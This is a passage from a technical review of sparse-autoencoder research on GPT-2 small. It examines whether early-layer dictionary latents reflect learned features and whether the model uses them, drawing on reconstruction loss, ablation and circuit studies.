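$$\kappa = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[(z-\bar z)^4\big]}{\big(\operatorname{mean}\big[(z-\bar z)^2\big]\big)^2} - 3.$$

Across GPT-2 small's layers, a statistic that is zero for a normal distribution is close to zero for random directions, higher for autoencoder directions, and highest for ICA components. Autoencoder directions are therefore not just random directions in the residual stream, even in the early layers.

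This doesn't show that the blocks have learned anything, because a random network could also have directions with high kurtosis. For a feature that is on for a small fraction $q$ of tokens and off otherwise, $\kappa$ is about $1/q$. A perfect detector for a word that makes up one token in 300 has an excess kurtosis of about 295, whether the word's vector is trained or random. The comparison uses random directions in a trained network, so it cannot replace a comparison with a network that has random weights.

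Liu and Han also labelled 50 randomly chosen components from GPT-2 small's embeddings and later layers. They were highly confident in 44 of the labels, and 23 of the 50 components mainly represented words. One at layer 1 responds to "after", with a score of about −22 in two test sentences (the sign is arbitrary in ICA). Replacing "after" with "when" in one of them changes the score to about −1. Finding such features therefore doesn't require an autoencoder with tens of thousands of latents.

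Their measure of context could also make the random-weight control more informative. For each component, they take examples where it responds strongly and run the model on only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 11. The effective receptive field is the average number of tokens needed before the component is again among the 15 strongest. In the early layers, most components need only the current token or a few tokens, but some need more. Unlike entropy, this measure could distinguish a latent for "stop" from one for "don't stop". But shortening the text also moves the token to an earlier position, which may affect the result in a model with learned position embeddings.

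Even features that depend on context need a comparison with random weights. Liu and Han used a paragraph in which "bank" means a financial institution in some places and a river's edge in others. The word's embedding is the same each time, but after the first block, the components for "grassy bank" include ones labelled "Town, Village" and "Water". The paragraph has already mentioned a village by a river, so the first attention layer may have learned to bring in relevant context, but a random attention layer would also mix in vectors from earlier words.

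### What remains to be tested in GPT-2 small

Heap and colleagues tested only Pythia, and Korznikov and colleagues only Gemma and Llama. No dictionary in Neuronpedia's list of public releases for GPT-2 small is labeled as coming from a version with random weights. The closest evidence therefore comes from Pythia-160m, but that model represents position differently from GPT-2 small, and Heap and colleagues' autoencoders enforce sparsity differently from Bloom's.

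A direct test would compare GPT-2 small with a copy that keeps its embeddings but has randomised blocks, training new autoencoders on layers 1 to 4 of both networks with the same settings. Researchers could score the labels and also change the preceding token to count how many latents respond only to particular pairs, such as "Hong Kong". A random network might have some of these by accident. If the trained network had many more, that would be evidence of learned computation, even if both networks' latents were equally easy to label.

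## Does GPT-2 small use these features?

A latent can have an accurate label and still have no effect on GPT-2 small's predictions. To test whether the model uses a dictionary's features, researchers change the model's activations and measure the effect on its output. They can replace the whole residual stream at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, or remove the contribution of a single latent.

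### Replacing a layer with its reconstruction

According to *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, the model's loss rises from about 3.3 to 3.33 when the reconstruction replaces the activations at layer 1, and to 3.48 at layer 3. On a typical prediction, the probability of the correct token therefore falls by about 3% at layer 1 and 16% at layer 3. These averages may hide larger failures. A commenter who tried a similar replacement at one layer of GPT-2 small found that the loss stayed about the same on most of the data but rose in a long tail of cases.

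Bloom called the results pretty good. Another commenter objected that a loss increase of 0.3, close to the largest in Bloom's table, is roughly the difference on the Pile between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. By that standard, the increase of 0.18 at layer 3 is more than half the effect of a sevenfold change in model size. The commenter also noted that Bloom had replaced only one layer at a time, and suspected that the errors would add up, perhaps worse than linearly, if he replaced them all. If the increases simply added up, replacing layers 0 to 4 together would raise the loss by 0.44. Replacing all 12 layers would raise it by 1.67, which would cut the typical probability of the correct token to about a fifth of its original value. Nobody in the discussion had measured the actual total.

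One commenter agreed that the comparison with smaller models was probably about right, but warned that the two losses come from different texts and tokenizers. There is also no GPT-2 model smaller than GPT-2 small to compare with. Bloom conceded that the results were good only by the standard of his earlier attempts. He compared the autoencoder to a DNA sequencer, whose measurements can be fairly accurate and still useless for rebuilding the original. If the sequencer gets one or two letters of a gene wrong, bacteria that receive the printed gene may die.

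Another participant asked whether the loss on general text matters to someone who only wants to explain one task. The objector replied that any method can reconstruct the activations perfectly on a narrow enough set of texts. For a single token, a researcher could call the whole activation vector a feature and describe each layer as a map from one such feature to the next. That description would not explain how the model handles other inputs. The other side answered that existing explanations of how GPT-2 small completes the John-and-Mary sentences generalise fairly well, and that a large model may consist of a huge number of crude rules.

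A layer 0 dictionary with one latent for every token and every position could reconstruct every vector exactly and leave the loss unchanged. A dictionary that builds each token from a dozen shared latents could do the same. These dictionaries contain different features, and the loss can't be used to determine which of them, if either, matches the features the later layers use. A small loss increase is therefore evidence that the reconstruction keeps the information GPT-2 small needs, but not that the model uses each latent separately.

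### Errors that do more harm than random ones

The loss increase also depends on the direction of the error, as Gurnee (2024) showed in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*. For each stream vector, Gurnee chose a random vector as far from the original as Bloom's reconstruction was. Gurnee then ran GPT-2 small with each of the two in place of the original and calculated the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new output probabilities are from the original ones. The test used two million tokens in 128-token passages, the length Bloom trained on.

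In every layer, including the early ones, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. Shrinkage does not explain the gap, because shortening the original vectors to the length of the reconstructions had almost no effect. A build-up of errors across a passage does not explain it either. When Gurnee replaced the vector at only one position in each of 16,000 passages, the reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of the random vector.

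A short calculation shows what such a ratio means. For a small error $e$, the divergence is roughly

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top H e,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction in the stream. A random error spreads over all 768 dimensions, so its effect reflects their average sensitivity. A ratio of 4.5 means that the autoencoder's errors lie in directions about 4.5 times as sensitive as the average. This would happen, for example, if the output depended equally on 170 of the dimensions and ignored the rest, and the errors lay entirely within those 170.

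One commenter thought the result might reflect well on the autoencoders. If a dictionary has the right directions but gets their strengths slightly wrong, its errors lie along directions that later layers use. A random error is nearly perpendicular to all those directions, so it interferes with them only slightly, and the model may filter that interference out. Gurnee replied that, if so, every reconstruction should do unusual harm. But in a layer 6 test that compared individual reconstructions with 500 random vectors each, some did about as much harm as the random vectors, while others did far more.

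Gurnee suggested that the sparsity penalty might cause the autoencoder to leave out some features that are active very often. Gurnee also suggested that random vectors might be a poor comparison, because the stream varies much more in some directions than in others. Later work favours a problem with the comparison. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), follow-up studies by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim found that the gap disappears when a different kind of perturbation is the baseline. The gap may therefore exist because random errors are unusually harmless, while the autoencoder's errors do an ordinary amount of harm. Even then, the loss increase at layer 3 would still be 0.18.

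A lack of latents for rare tokens does not seem to explain the gap either. Gurnee found almost no correlation between a token's frequency and the size of the gap, although the tokens with the largest average gaps at layer 6 looked rare. The best predictor of a large gap at one layer was a large gap at other layers, so some tokens in some contexts are hard for all of Bloom's dictionaries.

A commenter tested the attention and MLP outputs of the first two blocks and found the first attention layer's output far more sensitive to noise than those of other layers. The test compared the autoencoder's reconstructions with randomly perturbed outputs that had the same cosine similarity to the original. For the first attention layer, the random errors changed the predictions more than the autoencoder did, with a divergence of apparently about 2.6 compared with 0.46. A modest error in a dictionary for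 this layer can therefore change the predictions a lot.

### Removing the latent for one token

Replacement tests all the latents in a dictionary at once, whereas Cho and colleagues removed single-token latents one at a time. They selected latents whose decoder direction lies close to one token's embedding. In GPT-2 small, they tested 220 of these from one of Bloom's dictionaries, but they do not say which layer the dictionary came from.

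The experiment measured how removing a latent changes the logit of the latent's own token, which is the token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The model ran on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText. Wherever the latent was active, its contribution $f_i d_i$ was subtracted from the residual stream before the remaining layers ran, where $f_i$ is the latent's activation and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. For comparison, the experiment also removed randomly chosen latents with similar average activations.

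Removing the single-token latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing the others, with a p-value of about $10^{-80}$. Such a small p-value shows that the difference is not due to chance, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is. Cho and colleagues also report that only 59 of the 220 latents (26.8%) showed "recovery", meaning that the token's rank stayed within twice its original value. In their seven tests on other models, between 62% and 98% of the latents showed recovery. They interpret low recovery as a sign that the model relies critically on the latent.

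Cho and colleagues measure the token's rank with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix directly to the stream at the layer where they removed the latent. No later layer has run at that point, so the test cannot detect later layers putting the missing token back, although the word "recovery" suggests this. The 26.8% is how often the rest of the stream already pointed towards the token strongly enough to keep its rank.

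The drop in the logit has a similar problem, because GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both input and output. Let $e$ be the embedding of the latent's token, and let $\Delta$ be the total change in the outputs of all later layers when the latent is missing. If the final rescaling is a fixed factor $s$, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = -s\,f_i\,(e \cdot d_i) + s\,(e \cdot \Delta).$$

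The first term is the direct effect of removing the direction, and only the second depends on how later layers use the latent. The first term is negative for every latent in the test because Cho and colleagues selected latents whose directions $d_i$ are close to $e$, so the logit would fall even if no later layer used the latent.

A lower logit also does not necessarily make the model's predictions worse. At the position of "follow", the logit for "follow" is the model's score for the word appearing twice in a row, which rarely happens. Removing a latent that points along the embedding could therefore leave the predictions as good as before, as McDougall and colleagues found when they subtracted the whole embedding.

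Cho and colleagues also used the logit lens at later layers, and in GPT-2 small they found a significant effect at every one they tested. But the residual stream is a running sum, so a direction missing at one layer stays missing at every later one unless some layer adds it back. This result may therefore be the same direct effect measured again. A better test would add $f_i d_i$ back just before the output. Any remaining change in the output would come from later layers that had used the latent, and measuring the loss on the actual next token would show whether that change matters.

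### The control for similarity to the embedding

Cho and colleagues recognised that their way of choosing latents could produce the effect by itself. As a control, they instead removed other latents whose directions were equally close to the token's embedding. They did this for five layers of Gemma 2 2B and four of Llama-3.1-8B, but not for GPT-2 small.

Cho and colleagues wanted five controls for each latent, all with a cosine similarity to the embedding within 0.02 of the latent's own, but a typical latent had at most two. They made up the rest with the nearest alternatives, which left a median difference in cosine similarity of 0.18 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama. The table shows the average change in the logit at the earliest layers they tested.

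| Model and layer | Single-token latents | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 1 | −0.009 | −0.003 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | −0.510 | −0.221 |

The single-token latents had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers, all except layer 6 of Gemma. Cho and colleagues conclude that similarity to the embedding explains only part of the effect. However, the controls were less similar to the embedding than the latents they stood in for, so their direct effect should be smaller anyway.

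A subset of 315 closely matched controls from Gemma gives stronger evidence. Their median effect was almost exactly zero, compared with −0.0032 for the single-token latents. This comparison may still be weak, because Cho and colleagues measured the controls at the positions where the single-token latent fires. Removing a control that is inactive there has no effect, so if most of the controls were inactive, their median effect would be zero whatever their directions. Restricting the comparison to controls that are active at the same positions would resolve this.

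The Gemma results also show how small the effect can be in early layers. In the first quarter of Gemma 2 2B's layers, removing a single-token latent lowered the logit by an average of 0.006 or 0.020, depending on the dictionary, compared with 0.18 or 0.26 in the last quarter. Cho and colleagues argue that early latents matter in another way, because across their Gemma models, removing an early latent caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers after it as removing a late one. But in a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about eight times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. If the total is a sum over those layers, much of the difference could come from counting more of them.

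### Dictionaries trained to preserve the output

Braun and colleagues trained dictionaries to preserve GPT-2 small's output. These should need fewer latents than standard dictionaries if the standard ones contain latents the model does not need. The layer 2 results allow the two types to be compared at similar loss increases and at similar numbers of active latents.

| Compared at similar | Training objective | Active latents per token | Live latents | Loss increase |
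|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss increase | stream at layer 2 | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| Loss increase | output | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| Loss increase | output and later layers | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| Active latents | stream at layer 2 | 18.4 | 18,000 | 0.101 |
| Active latents | output | 18.6 | 20,000 | 0.043 |
| Active latents | output and later layers | 17.9 | 15,000 | 0.039 |

When both dictionaries increase the loss by about 0.015, the one trained on the output and later layers uses half as many active latents per token as the standard one and has fewer than half as many live latents. When both use about 18 active latents per token, its loss increase is less than 40% of the standard dictionary's. The standard dictionary at layer 2 evidently uses much of its capacity to represent variation that has little effect on the output.

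Part of this advantage arises because the end-to-end dictionaries train on a quantity very close to the one in the test. Braun and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a good explanation of a network should account for its performance. In their main experiments at layer 6, they also checked whether the standard dictionaries did worse because they were too small or undertrained. Neither increasing the number of latents from 46,080 to 76,800 nor doubling the training data noticeably improved the results.

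A more serious concern is that the dictionaries trained only on the output, at both layer 2 and layer 6, cause large errors in later layers. With them inserted, the model may therefore reach the right output through different computations from its usual ones. At layer 6, two of these dictionaries trained from different random starting points also learned quite different latents. Dictionaries also trained on later layers largely avoid both problems, so they are a better guide to what the model uses.

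An end-to-end dictionary can use fewer latents either by leaving out features or by merging similar ones, so these numbers do not show that GPT-2 small ignores half of the features in a standard dictionary. Braun and colleagues found signs of merging. At layer 6, latents in the standard dictionary are on average closer in direction to their nearest neighbours than latents in either end-to-end dictionary are, and the same is mostly true at the other layers. These similar latents may represent distinctions that help to reconstruct the stream but hardly affect the predictions.

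This could apply to many token features at layer 2. The standard dictionary with 73.5 active latents has 41,000 live latents, enough for about four fifths of the vocabulary to have one each. The matching end-to-end dictionary has 18,000, so most tokens must share latents or have none, yet the loss rises by only 0.015. The model may still distinguish all the tokens, since a combination of shared latents can identify a token, as it does at layer 0. Braun and colleagues did not count the token features in either dictionary, but both dictionaries are on Neuronpedia, so others could count them.

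The useful latents are at least as easy to interpret as the rest. Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label about 200 latents from each dictionary and scored the labels by simulation. At layer 2, the latents trained on the output and later layers scored higher than the standard ones when the dictionaries increased the model's loss by similar amounts, but not when they had similar numbers of active latents. The standard latents' lower scores in the first comparison may therefore come from the extra active latents that the standard dictionary needs to reach the same loss.

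### Following early latents to a behaviour

Circuit studies test whether features matter for a particular prediction. Dunefsky and colleagues traced the year-completion task back to early latents, and Kissane and colleagues did the same for the "Amanda" prompt, but both only calculated how much each latent contributes. Changing the latents and checking whether the model's behaviour also changes gives stronger evidence that the model uses them.

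Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the John-and-Mary task. To complete the sentence, GPT-2 small has to detect which name occurs twice and then choose the other one. The known circuit begins partly with attention heads in blocks 0 and 3 that detect repeated tokens. Makelov and colleagues first built a reference dictionary from the facts that matter for the task, namely the two names and their order. For instance, the feature for Mary as the recipient is

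$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \operatorname{mean}(a \mid \text{recipient is Mary}) - \operatorname{mean}(a),$$

where $a$ is the output of an attention head. They then compared autoencoders for the same outputs with this reference.

One test replaces the heads' outputs with their reconstructions and measures whether the model still prefers the correct name. Another keeps only what the reconstruction misses, by replacing $a$ with

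$$\operatorname{mean}(a) + (a - \hat{a}).$$

If the model can still do the task, the autoencoder has missed information that the model uses. In a third test, the researchers edit the latents, for example to replace one name with another, and check whether the prediction changes accordingly.

Makelov and colleagues found interpretable latents for the task both in autoencoders trained on its prompts and in autoencoders trained on OpenWebText. With some of the autoencoders trained on the prompts, they could edit the names and their order about as well as with the reference dictionary. This is good evidence that such directions can control what the model does. It is weaker evidence about the early layers, because they changed whole groups of heads together, and the group that detects repeated names also includes heads in blocks 5 and 6. The work also doesn't directly test the public residual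 stream dictionaries, which were trained on general text.

General dictionaries can lose information needed for this task, as Kissane and colleagues' dictionary did at the first attention layer. A head's most obvious latents can also be a poor guide to its role. Head 0.1 is one of the heads in block 0 that detect repeated names, but when Kissane and colleagues inspected it, its top latents mostly concerned the word "of".

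The number of latents that matter depends on the distinction the model must make. A researcher in the discussion of Bloom's post kept only the strongest latents in a reconstruction of the residual stream and checked which name the next attention head attended to. With three latents, the head attended to "Mary" over "John", as it had with the original stream. When the researcher replaced "John" with "Martha", more latents were needed. A label based on the strongest latent may therefore explain an easy distinction but miss the weakly firing latents that separate similar tokens.

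A latent can predict the model's behaviour very well without causing it. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi give an example from layer 8. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 John-and-Mary prompts in which the object was "the keys", compared with 19 of 255 with other objects. A latent labelled as concerning cryptographic keys fired strongly on the prompts with "the keys" and hardly at all on the rest. Removing it at every position did not fix the failures, and the model got two of the 45 prompts right instead of three. Earlier layers had already processed the word "keys", and other latents at layer 8 may also have represented it. The same test on an early latent would leave more layers to respond to the change.
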